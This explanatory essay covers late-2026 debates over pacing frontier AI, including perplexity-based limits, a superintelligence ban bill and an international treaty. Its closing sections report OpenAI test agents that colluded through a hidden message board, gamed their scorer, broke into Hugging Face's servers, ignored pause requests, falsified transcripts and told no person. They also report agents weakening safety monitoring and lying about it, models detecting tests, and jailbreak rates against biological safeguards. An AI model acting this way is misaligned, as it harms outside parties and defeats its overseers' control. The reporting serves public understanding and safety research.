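On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made their own proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to show that their safeguards work before crossing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on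 Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes Altman and Brockman as saying they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

In one respect this goes further than Amodei did in September, when he wanted time to make AI systems aligned. Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. If they are right, some limit would have to stay in place even after alignment was solved. Amodei wrote about the rate of progress, whereas OpenAI proposed a series of stopping points between which a company could go as fast as it liked.

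Stopping points need a measure so that everyone can tell when a model has reached one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a measure eight days earlier. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most methods in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from something simpler, namely training a model to predict an enormous amount of data. The better the model predicts, the more it must have learned about whatever produced the data. Being able to follow a proof, for instance, helps a great deal in predicting its last line.

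Perplexity measures how well a model predicts. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it gives every possible next token a probability. To score a model, researchers take a text it has not seen and look up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (1 ÷ (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*)

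Suppose a text is two tokens long, and a weak model gives the first token a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. The product is 1/16, and the square root of 16 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. This is the same perplexity as guessing among four equally likely tokens. A better model gives each token a probability of 1/2, so the product is 1/4 and the perplexity is 2. Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score 1.

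Researchers usually report the logarithm of this number, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns by predicting text.) With natural logarithms, the two models in the example have losses of about 1.39 and 0.69.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expected further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. If he also uses natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of about 2, the same as the better model above. He admitted he didn't know what these abilities would be. He also expected models to get better at noticing when someone is testing them, and current methods of checking their alignment to get worse. He therefore wanted companies to agree on a limit and stay within it until they had reached a definite milestone in monitoring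 AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

### What OpenAI's numbers show

Pachocki also published the scores of OpenAI's own models. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed them for the evaluator METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of their training. From 2022 to early 2026 log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

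These small numbers make a large difference to anyone trying to set a limit. At the older rate, OpenAI's models would have taken about eleven months to pass through Pachocki's window from 0.7 to 0.68. At the newer rate, they would take less than seven weeks, which leaves little time to design tests for abilities that nobody has predicted.

The curve supports Amodei's claim that progress had sped up, although the break comes a few months before the summer he mentioned. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took it as overdue confirmation from one of the closed companies that this stage of training was still improving. The curve doesn't show why progress sped up. AI systems may have found the improvements, or OpenAI may have used more computing power or better data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher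 Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. Measurements from other companies would help, and Anthropic supplied some in December.

### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed Pachocki's article, published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, and called loss an excellent research tool. But he saw three problems with using it as a limit.

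His main objection was that loss measures only the first stage of training. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a scoring system rewards its successes. This second stage can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss at all. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) ("OpenAI proposes an AI 'speed limit sign', Anthropic replies that one measure isn't enough") gives his examples, with scores from Anthropic's combined measure of ability:

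| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | nearly the same as o1's | 127 |
| o1 | nearly the same as GPT-4o's | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | lower than o3's | 137 |
| o3 | higher than GPT-4.5's | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was the more capable model. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, although their scores differed by 22 points. Mowshowitz finds the same pattern over a longer period. OpenAI's curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, so a limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed most of what the company did in that time.

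Kaplan's second objection was that companies could cheat. By adjusting how it trains a model, a company could make the loss look worse without making the model any weaker, and so stay within the limit. Even an honest company might run into a related problem. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 1/16. If the word counts as one token, the perplexity is 16. If another company's system splits the same word into two tokens, and its model gives each of them 1/4, the probability of the whole word is still 1/16 but the perplexity is 4. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would place Anthropic's models misleadingly close to any shared limit. Companies could fix the token problem by dividing by the number of characters instead, but that would take a detailed agreement and someone to enforce it.

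Finally, Kaplan argued that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thought was more likely to produce misalignment. A model trained with rewards may learn to fool the system that grants them, as OpenAI's agents tried to do with their grader. Models earn these rewards in practice settings called environments. Anthropic has thousands of them, and Kaplan said there was evidence that faulty ones had contributed to some recent incidents.

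A limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of AI progress, according to one estimate. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied open-weight models, which anyone can download, and compared reasoning models with the same underlying perplexity. Their ability still rose about 52% as fast as that of the best open-weight models overall. Ivanov doubts that the figure carries over neatly to the leading companies. The limit could easily slow progress less than this, because companies would put more effort into whatever it doesn't restrict.

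Half speed would still be much slower, so Kaplan's objections are more an argument against using perplexity alone than against limits. Pachocki's text already refers to limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan also wanted to track a model's overall ability once training is finished, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Adding measures makes the limit harder to cheat but gives the companies more to disagree about. The speedup in AI research is closest to what Amodei feared in September, but it is probably also the hardest to measure. A company can compute a loss in an afternoon, but it may need months to work out how much faster its researchers are with AI than without it.

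### Why they keep building

Dave Karpf questions why the chiefs don't simply stop if they believe all this. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive companies into a race to the bottom, but observes that Anthropic is currently winning that race. In his newsletter the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei was very concerned, but not enough to delay the stock listing.

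Amodei answers that staying out would achieve little. Others, including some authoritarian governments, would build the technology anyway, and the world would lose the benefits of a careful builder. He calls his alternative a "race to the top", in which a company shows that careful development can also succeed commercially, and its competitors feel pressure to copy it. He returned to the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll.

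This position can be consistent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of disaster is 20% if the careful company stays out and 15% if it takes part. A 15% chance would be appalling, but the company should still take part. That conclusion depends on the second number, however. A strong competitor also makes everyone else hurry. If that effect outweighs the company's good example, taking part might raise the risk to 22%, and by the same reasoning, the company should leave.

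In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that Anthropic encourages others to race towards both better practices and superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate, so he does not think the first effect makes up for the second. He also notes that a company can set a good example from second place, which Amodei accepts. This last point seems harder to answer, because it questions only how fast a careful company should go, without disputing its reasons for existing.

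Some evidence suggests that AI companies follow each other's good examples. When Amodei promised outside evaluators, Altman matched the promise the same day. OpenAI published its loss curve in November and Anthropic followed twelve days later, so Anthropic doesn't always have to go first. But both cases involved letting outsiders see more, which is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than holding back a model.

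There is less evidence that the companies have actually held back. In August, before any of the September statements, OpenAI said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. Berkowitz mentions this along with Anthropic's back-and-forth on whether slowing down alone was worthwhile. A company can evidently delay one model alone when it sees a specific danger. Yet by late November, OpenAI's curve extended past GPT-6.2 Astra to an unreleased internal model that scored clearly better still.

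## Critics who want a halt and critics who distrust the companies

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September 2026 and left the industry. He didn't think either company was acting responsibly. Amodei responded to the same fears with a plan to build more slowly, but Coxon and politicians such as Senator Bernie Sanders think a slower race would still lead towards a superintelligence nobody can control. Other critics distrust the warnings themselves because they come from companies that might profit if people believe them.

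### Coxon's resignation

Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because he considered Anthropic more cautious, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. He stayed four months. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what would happen later, since a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He also thought that people in the industry were sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI or China, which helped them justify pressing ahead.

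His other reason was that models were becoming harder to monitor. He said they can now detect when someone is testing them, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". A safety test is informative only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is checking, so a model that detects tests could pass all of them and still be dangerous.

Coxon was therefore making a forecast about incentives. He did not report any wrongdoing, so "whistleblower", the word in the Axios headline, is a slightly odd description. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* similarly notes that he never called the companies' safety work fake, only inadequate given the pressure on it. This may be why Amodei could accept so much of his argument. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with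 him." The two differed mainly over what to do about the problem.

Many reports of the resignation included an estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans, but the estimate came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, not from Coxon. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he gave no odds of his own in the posts that news outlets quoted. In a reply printed in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% "within the next decade", which means by about 2036. paddo's summary says "this decade" instead, which would be a much more alarming claim.

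Hubinger is probably the second of the two Anthropic researchers Reuters mentioned in its report from Doonbeg, though Reuters may have meant Samuel Marks, who also spoke out. Marks leads Anthropic's work on how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. He wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

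Nobody can check a figure like 10%, and Axios makes the same point about the warnings in general. Hubinger also wrote in his reply that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". That statement is more useful as evidence because he runs the team that is supposed to find such a plan and should know whether one exists.

Coxon called on other AI staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). If enough of them left, development would slow without any law. But the people most likely to follow him out are the most worried, and a company that loses them might become less careful while moving nearly as fast.

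### Sanders's ban

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wanted the government to impose a halt. On 10 August, Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) published part of a letter in which he asked Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg to pause development and warned that lawmakers would step in if they didn't. On 3 September he and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

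The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. The pause would last until a new cabinet-level department had rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves them.

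Sen. Bernie Sanders bases part of his argument on the companies' own promises. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, his office recalls that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said they would stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and claims that none has taken meaningful steps to back this up. OpenAI did decide in August to slow work on Astra, but it released Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill.

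The bill's definition of superintelligence is a more serious problem. Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* counts as superintelligence any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The term normally means AI that far exceeds people, and the best models of 2026 arguably meet the bill's lower standard already. Read literally, the permanent ban might cover products that millions of people use, leaving little for the temporary pause to cover.

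The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is much closer to what Coxon fears. But a regulator would have to find that ability through testing before anyone used it, and the model may detect that it is being tested.

Some AI company staff supported the bill anyway. Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press story from the day the sponsors unveiled the bill, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thought superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind and was speaking only for himself, thought the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. The same story described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress,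 which had struggled to agree on much weaker rules.

An American ban would not bind other countries, so the bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence. The bill doesn't describe those agreements.

### What a halt would forbid

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley that has long warned about superintelligence, has drafted such an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would stop AI from becoming more capable but let people keep using existing models.

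Their draft avoids the problem with Sanders's definition by limiting the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, which is easier to measure. It counts this in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each roughly one addition or multiplication. The draft would ban training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave training below 10²² unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit.

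*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets out similar rules article by article. It adds a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model, so it covers the reinforcement learning that Kaplan said a perplexity limit would miss.

Both versions also forbid some research, which the MIRI team admits is "normally a bad idea". Better algorithms let a developer do more with the same computing power, so a limit on computing power alone would gradually stop working. The treaty's restricted list includes better training methods, ways to train across ordinary consumer computers, and more efficient AI chips. Exceptions would allow narrower work, such as research on self-driving cars.

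The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once alignment research has been solving its problems successfully for years. The length of the halt is their main disagreement with Amodei, who thought that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. If alignment takes decades, his plan only postpones the disaster, but if two years would be enough, a long halt gives up many cures for very little extra safety. Scher and colleagues accept that even five years might help substantially, but they don't want to rely on that. They agree with Altman that a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable but, unlike him, conclude that everyone should stop.

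### How inspectors would check

Verification relies mainly on tracking chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised ones. Governments would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a declared site. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. The treaty mentions cameras, power measurements and rerunning a sample of the declared work to see if the results match.

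Training times help explain the 16-chip limit. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would take about 15 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about four years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could therefore break the rule on medium-sized training quite quickly, but would need years to train a forbidden model.

Checking compliance with the research ban would involve monitoring people. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so inspectors could interview them, and whistleblowers could report secret projects. The treaty would also let inspectors monitor some researchers' "employment status and whereabouts". A later MIRI paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), lists 28 possible mechanisms for this kind of checking.

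If a country suspected cheating, it could ask for a challenge inspection. If a majority of the treaty's executive council approved, inspectors would have to get access within 24 hours. That is probably too little time to remove a large data centre, though it might be enough to delete some files.

Enforcement would start with sanctions and similar pressure. As a last resort, the treaty would permit sabotage by hacking and military strikes on AI hardware, even in countries that never joined. Members would promise not to treat such strikes as aggression, but that promise would not bind a country outside the treaty, which might have nuclear weapons.

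### Where the agreement is weakest

Algorithmic progress is the biggest technical difficulty. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 27 in three years, and the 16-chip cluster could do in under eight weeks what had previously taken it four years. Progress can also be much faster than average. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, was worth about two years of progress by itself.

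The limits on chips work only if the research ban does, and the ban is harder to check. Inspectors can look for a data centre's heavy electricity use, but a new training method might start as a few lines in somebody's notebook. Testing the idea usually takes computing power, so inspectors have some chance of noticing. But if AI systems take over more of the research, inspectors will learn less from interviewing human experts.

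The proposal may also have little time left to work as drafted. The MIRI team wrote that a halt has to come before anyone trains AI that can substantially automate AI development. After that, governments would also need to control how people use existing models, with more invasive measures than the draft contains. By September 2026 Amodei was saying that recursive self-improvement had started across the industry. If he was right, the agreement probably needs to include those controls.

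While the chips exist, a government could also abandon the agreement and start training almost at once, leaving others little time to respond. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might delay that training by a decade or more, but would take away the AI that people already use. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips as an attempt at balance, and say a different balance may be better.

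Kratsios's warning about tyranny applies more strongly to the agreement than to anything Amodei proposed, since the agreement involves tracking researchers and supervising the world's AI chips. The MIRI team answers that the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That is a good answer if superintelligence is close, but if it is far off or impossible, governments would have gained a lot of power over research to prevent something that was not going to happen.

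The proposal would matter only if governments wanted an agreement. When Scher and colleagues published it in a conference volume in July 2026, they wrote that the political will still did not exist.

### Who gains from the warnings

Sacks had accused the companies of regulatory capture, or trying to control the rules meant to restrain them. This can happen even with a safety law the public needs, because a company can profit from the same law.

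Critics often combine this charge with another. Axios reports their view that Anthropic and OpenAI are exaggerating the power of their products to raise their valuations, and inviting regulation that would benefit them as the dominant companies. The evidence from that September counts somewhat against the accusation of hype. Coxon resigned two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gave up money to speak out. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but accusing the company of gambling with people's lives was unlikely to raise their price. Axios's reporters had also spoken to dozens of people inside the companies over several months, and found them increasingly frightened in private.

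That makes it likely that many of the staff are sincere, though they could still be wrong. Their sincerity can also make the companies look worse. The writer Cal Newport found Hubinger's reply more shocking than the resignation it answered, and he treats it as a threat in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

The investor Chamath Palihapitiya has linked the charge of self-interest to open source and concentrated power. People can run open-weight models without paying Anthropic or OpenAI, so these models limit what those companies can charge and how much control they have. They are also the hardest models to regulate, because nobody can recall one after its release. A law that made developers responsible for every later use of a model could end open release, even if lawmakers didn't intend that, and leave the strongest AI with a handful of companies. A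 testing law could avoid some of these effects by applying only to the most capable models, but open-weight developers would eventually build models that capable.

Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer, doubts that the evaluators are independent enough. Sacks had raised the same worry about METR's links to Anthropic's investors and staff. Even without such links, an evaluator who needs a company's permission to enter has a reason to avoid upsetting it. A legal right of entry would help but might not solve the whole problem. Under the treaty text, the country facing a challenge inspection has to approve the inspectors.

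The economist Alex Tabarrok replied that regulatory capture does not explain a call for a pause. Capture is a good explanation when a company asks for rules that hurt its competitors more than itself. A pause at the frontier hurts the leading companies most, because everyone behind them catches up. Open-weight developers, whom Palihapitiya wants to protect, would be among those who benefit most.

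This seems right about a pause that applies only to the leaders. It is less convincing about an agreement that keeps every company in its current position. The leaders would keep their customers, spend less on training and have no reason to fear being overtaken. Amodei's second step, in which frontier companies coordinate with an antitrust exemption, could become something like this if the companies wrote the terms. But the suspicion fits MIRI's agreement very badly, because investors value AI companies largely for models that don't exist yet, and a halt lasting decades would wipe out most of that value.

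People who distrust the companies can still disagree about what governments should do. Sanders, who calls the companies' owners "oligarchs", wants the state to stop the companies because he believes the warnings. Someone who distrusts the companies but doesn't believe the warnings will want the state to stay out.

### Critics on Trump's own side

Steve Bannon, a former White House adviser and still a Trump ally, agrees with Sanders about the danger. On 15 September, the day after Trump called the danger a hoax, Barrett (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*, reported that both men, who attended the same AI conference that week, thought unchecked AI was dangerous and that Washington was moving too slowly to rein it in. The next morning, Bannon again argued for slowing development in an interview with Inskeep (2026), *Steve Bannon shares why he think AI development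 needs to be slowed*. His support makes it harder to dismiss the issue as a left-wing cause, although agreeing that AI should slow down does not mean the two men agree on Sanders's bill.

On 10 September, three days before Trump spoke in Doonbeg, Solender and Curi (2026) revealed in *Scoop* that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, was investigating OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. "The American people deserve to know the details of what went on," Hawley wrote. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* that Hawley gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions, and called it reckless that testing had continued after OpenAI detected the behaviour.

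Kapko's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Hawley also used that week's warnings about existential risk to support his inquiry. But the inquiry doesn't depend on them, since a senator can ask why a company kept running a test that had gone wrong without believing that AI will kill everyone or that Anthropic and OpenAI have honest motives. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that senators from both parties sent OpenAI separate questions about the breach. Trump could say that Coxon's predictions won't come true, but that would not answer Hawley's questions about an attack that had already happened.

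## Could the harms Trump dismissed happen?

The evidence about attacks like the one Hawley was investigating is very different from the evidence about the extinction Coxon feared, so it helps to sort the predictions by kind:

- Uncontrolled agents do damage. This happened several times in 2026, always on a small scale.
- People use AI to do harm on purpose. Tests show that models now have some of the abilities this would take.
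- People lose control of AI systems and can't get it back. There are a few early signs, and experts disagree about what they mean.
- AI kills everyone. There is no direct evidence for this, and there could hardly be any in advance.

Taken literally, "won't happen" was already false when Trump said it, because the mildest of these harms had happened. It is harder to judge how much can be learned about large incidents from small ones.

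### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone on an isolated virtual computer with no internet access.

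Many of the exercises were probably impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report an estimate by the benchmark's creators that about 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into in the required way. The three investigators, from METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other.

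Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could use an internal store of software packages as a message board. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it.

They could have stopped at that point, because OpenAI's scoring program checked only the flag. But some agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had found it. Most of the work on the board then went into making the cheating look legitimate. (Words like "concluded" refer here to the reasoning that the models wrote out as they worked. It is the best evidence of why they acted as they did, though it may be incomplete.)

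This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where the agents expected to find records showing how the scorer worked. On 10 July one agent found login details that someone had left exposed on the internet. Hundreds of agents joined in the next day, and about 700 took part in all. They ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, copied a limited amount of private data and collected credentials for other systems, but none of this improved their scores.

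Amodei's argument relies on swarms being more capable than their members, and the investigation supports that claim. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others recruited agents that were running out of budget and pressed them to try experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks but give the group information. Wijk and colleagues think that even a very long-running single agent of similar ability could not have done some of what the group did. But agents also blocked each other's work and ignored requests to pause.

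Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but joined anyway. In OpenAI's account, one agent stopped because it had no authority to harm a real company, then carried on when another agent posted "GO". Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined. None of them told a person. According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, investigators found three to six agents that briefly considered doing so.

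### What OpenAI missed and what remains disputed

In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using a message board. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out the package store. Security staff rebuilt it, which wiped the board, but they didn't understand what the board had been for. OpenAI then resumed the tests. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the company took a week to learn of the breach. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced a break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible.

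The damage was small. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products, and Amodei conceded that nobody was hurt. The larger effect was on OpenAI itself, which locked away the research model and paused part of its training programme.

People still disagree about how much the test conditions were to blame. OpenAI had left out the protections that surround its public models. When it later ran similar tests with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Both findings are reassuring, but OpenAI was checking its own work, and it had improved the monitor using lessons from the incident. A company's strongest models also spend their first months in internal testing, so protections that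 cover only the public versions leave out the models most likely to cause trouble.

The extent of the intrusion is less clear. Between 13 and 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI had set the end of the period that Wijk and colleagues could investigate, so they looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July, and the company has said little about what followed. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Platformer, points out that the public evidence doesn't rule out that agents left hidden copies of themselves running or copied their own weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. Patel doubts that they did, because the consequences would be obvious by now.

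The records also have problems. The investigators had far more material than three people could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of that model. The investigators caught the model making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. The agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though every case the investigators found was a small and obvious trial. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter post with the same title, says the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. That is somewhat reassuring, but the false entries can still mislead people who read the transcripts.

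Forlini adds that OpenAI hasn't published the exact instructions it gave the agents. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions clearly allowed the agents to use only the specified weakness, so the agents were breaking an explicit rule. But without the text, outsiders can't judge whether another part of the instructions encouraged the agents to persist no matter what.

### Other incidents and how often agents cheat

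The attack was the most serious in a series of incidents. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June one agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government heard about it only in September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

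Most of the 19 cases came before OpenAI tightened its controls in the summer, but two newer cases suggest that the problem may not be shrinking. ABC News reported that on 20 October OpenAI described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of them falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had not found an explanation it considered satisfactory.

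A list of incidents can't show how common the behaviour is, because it includes only what a company notices and chooses to publish. Better monitoring could make the list longer even as the agents improve. Measuring rates requires tests that give every model the same opportunities to misbehave.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether five frontier models would cheat in its hacking exercises, and all five did, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI counted an action as cheating if the model left the permitted area or did something the rules explicitly banned. Nobody had told the models to cheat. When the testers asked about it afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. AISI treats its cheating rates as minimums because the automated monitor that counted the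 cases probably missed some.

In December, the security company Gray Swan published a broader comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 20 models on ordinary work tasks in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of these scenarios, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and then finished without reporting the deletion.

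OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, the highest. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) ("OpenAI and Anthropic AI agents cheat far less than competitors") reports rates of 4.1% for two Anthropic models and 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs.

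The spread suggests that cheating is avoidable in capable models, since the one that cheats least is also among the strongest. That is good evidence against the assumption in Amodei's essay that more capable agents will be about as misaligned as those of July. But a low rate can still mean many incidents. If a company ran a million agent tasks a day and 0.8% involved cheating, it would have 8,000 cases daily, nearly all of them trivial. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that the harm could grow even at a constant rate, because a more capable model can cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more damage.

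### Harm that people cause on purpose

These harms can happen without a misaligned model. Someone who wants to break into a company's network needs only a capable model that obeys, and on 1 December the AI Security Institute (AISI) published the clearest evidence yet of that capability. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into a simulated corporate network on every completed run without human help. The network, called Zero Energy, had stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in, and GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. As recently as April, AISI reported the first model to get through a small, weakly defended network.

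Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. However, AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the simulated network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start, so a customer using the public version against a real company would have a much harder time. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still responded to the result by saying that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

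A lot depends on how well the safeguards hold. Gray Swan measures this for chemical and biological weapons by trying to trick models into helping. GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against biological misuse failed in 2.9% of attempts, and Gemini 4 Neon's in 6.2%. An attacker can try repeatedly. If the attempts were independent, someone facing a 2.9% rate would have about an even chance of at least one success after 24 attempts, since 0.971²⁴ is about 0.49. In practice, the company might notice and close the account, and a single unsafe answer is far from enough to build a working weapon. The tests also don't measure how many people could make use of such an answer.

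### How fast AI research skill is growing

Amodei's other reason for urgency was that AI is speeding up AI research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured one part of this, which they call experimental research taste, meaning how well a researcher designs experiments and draws conclusions from the results.

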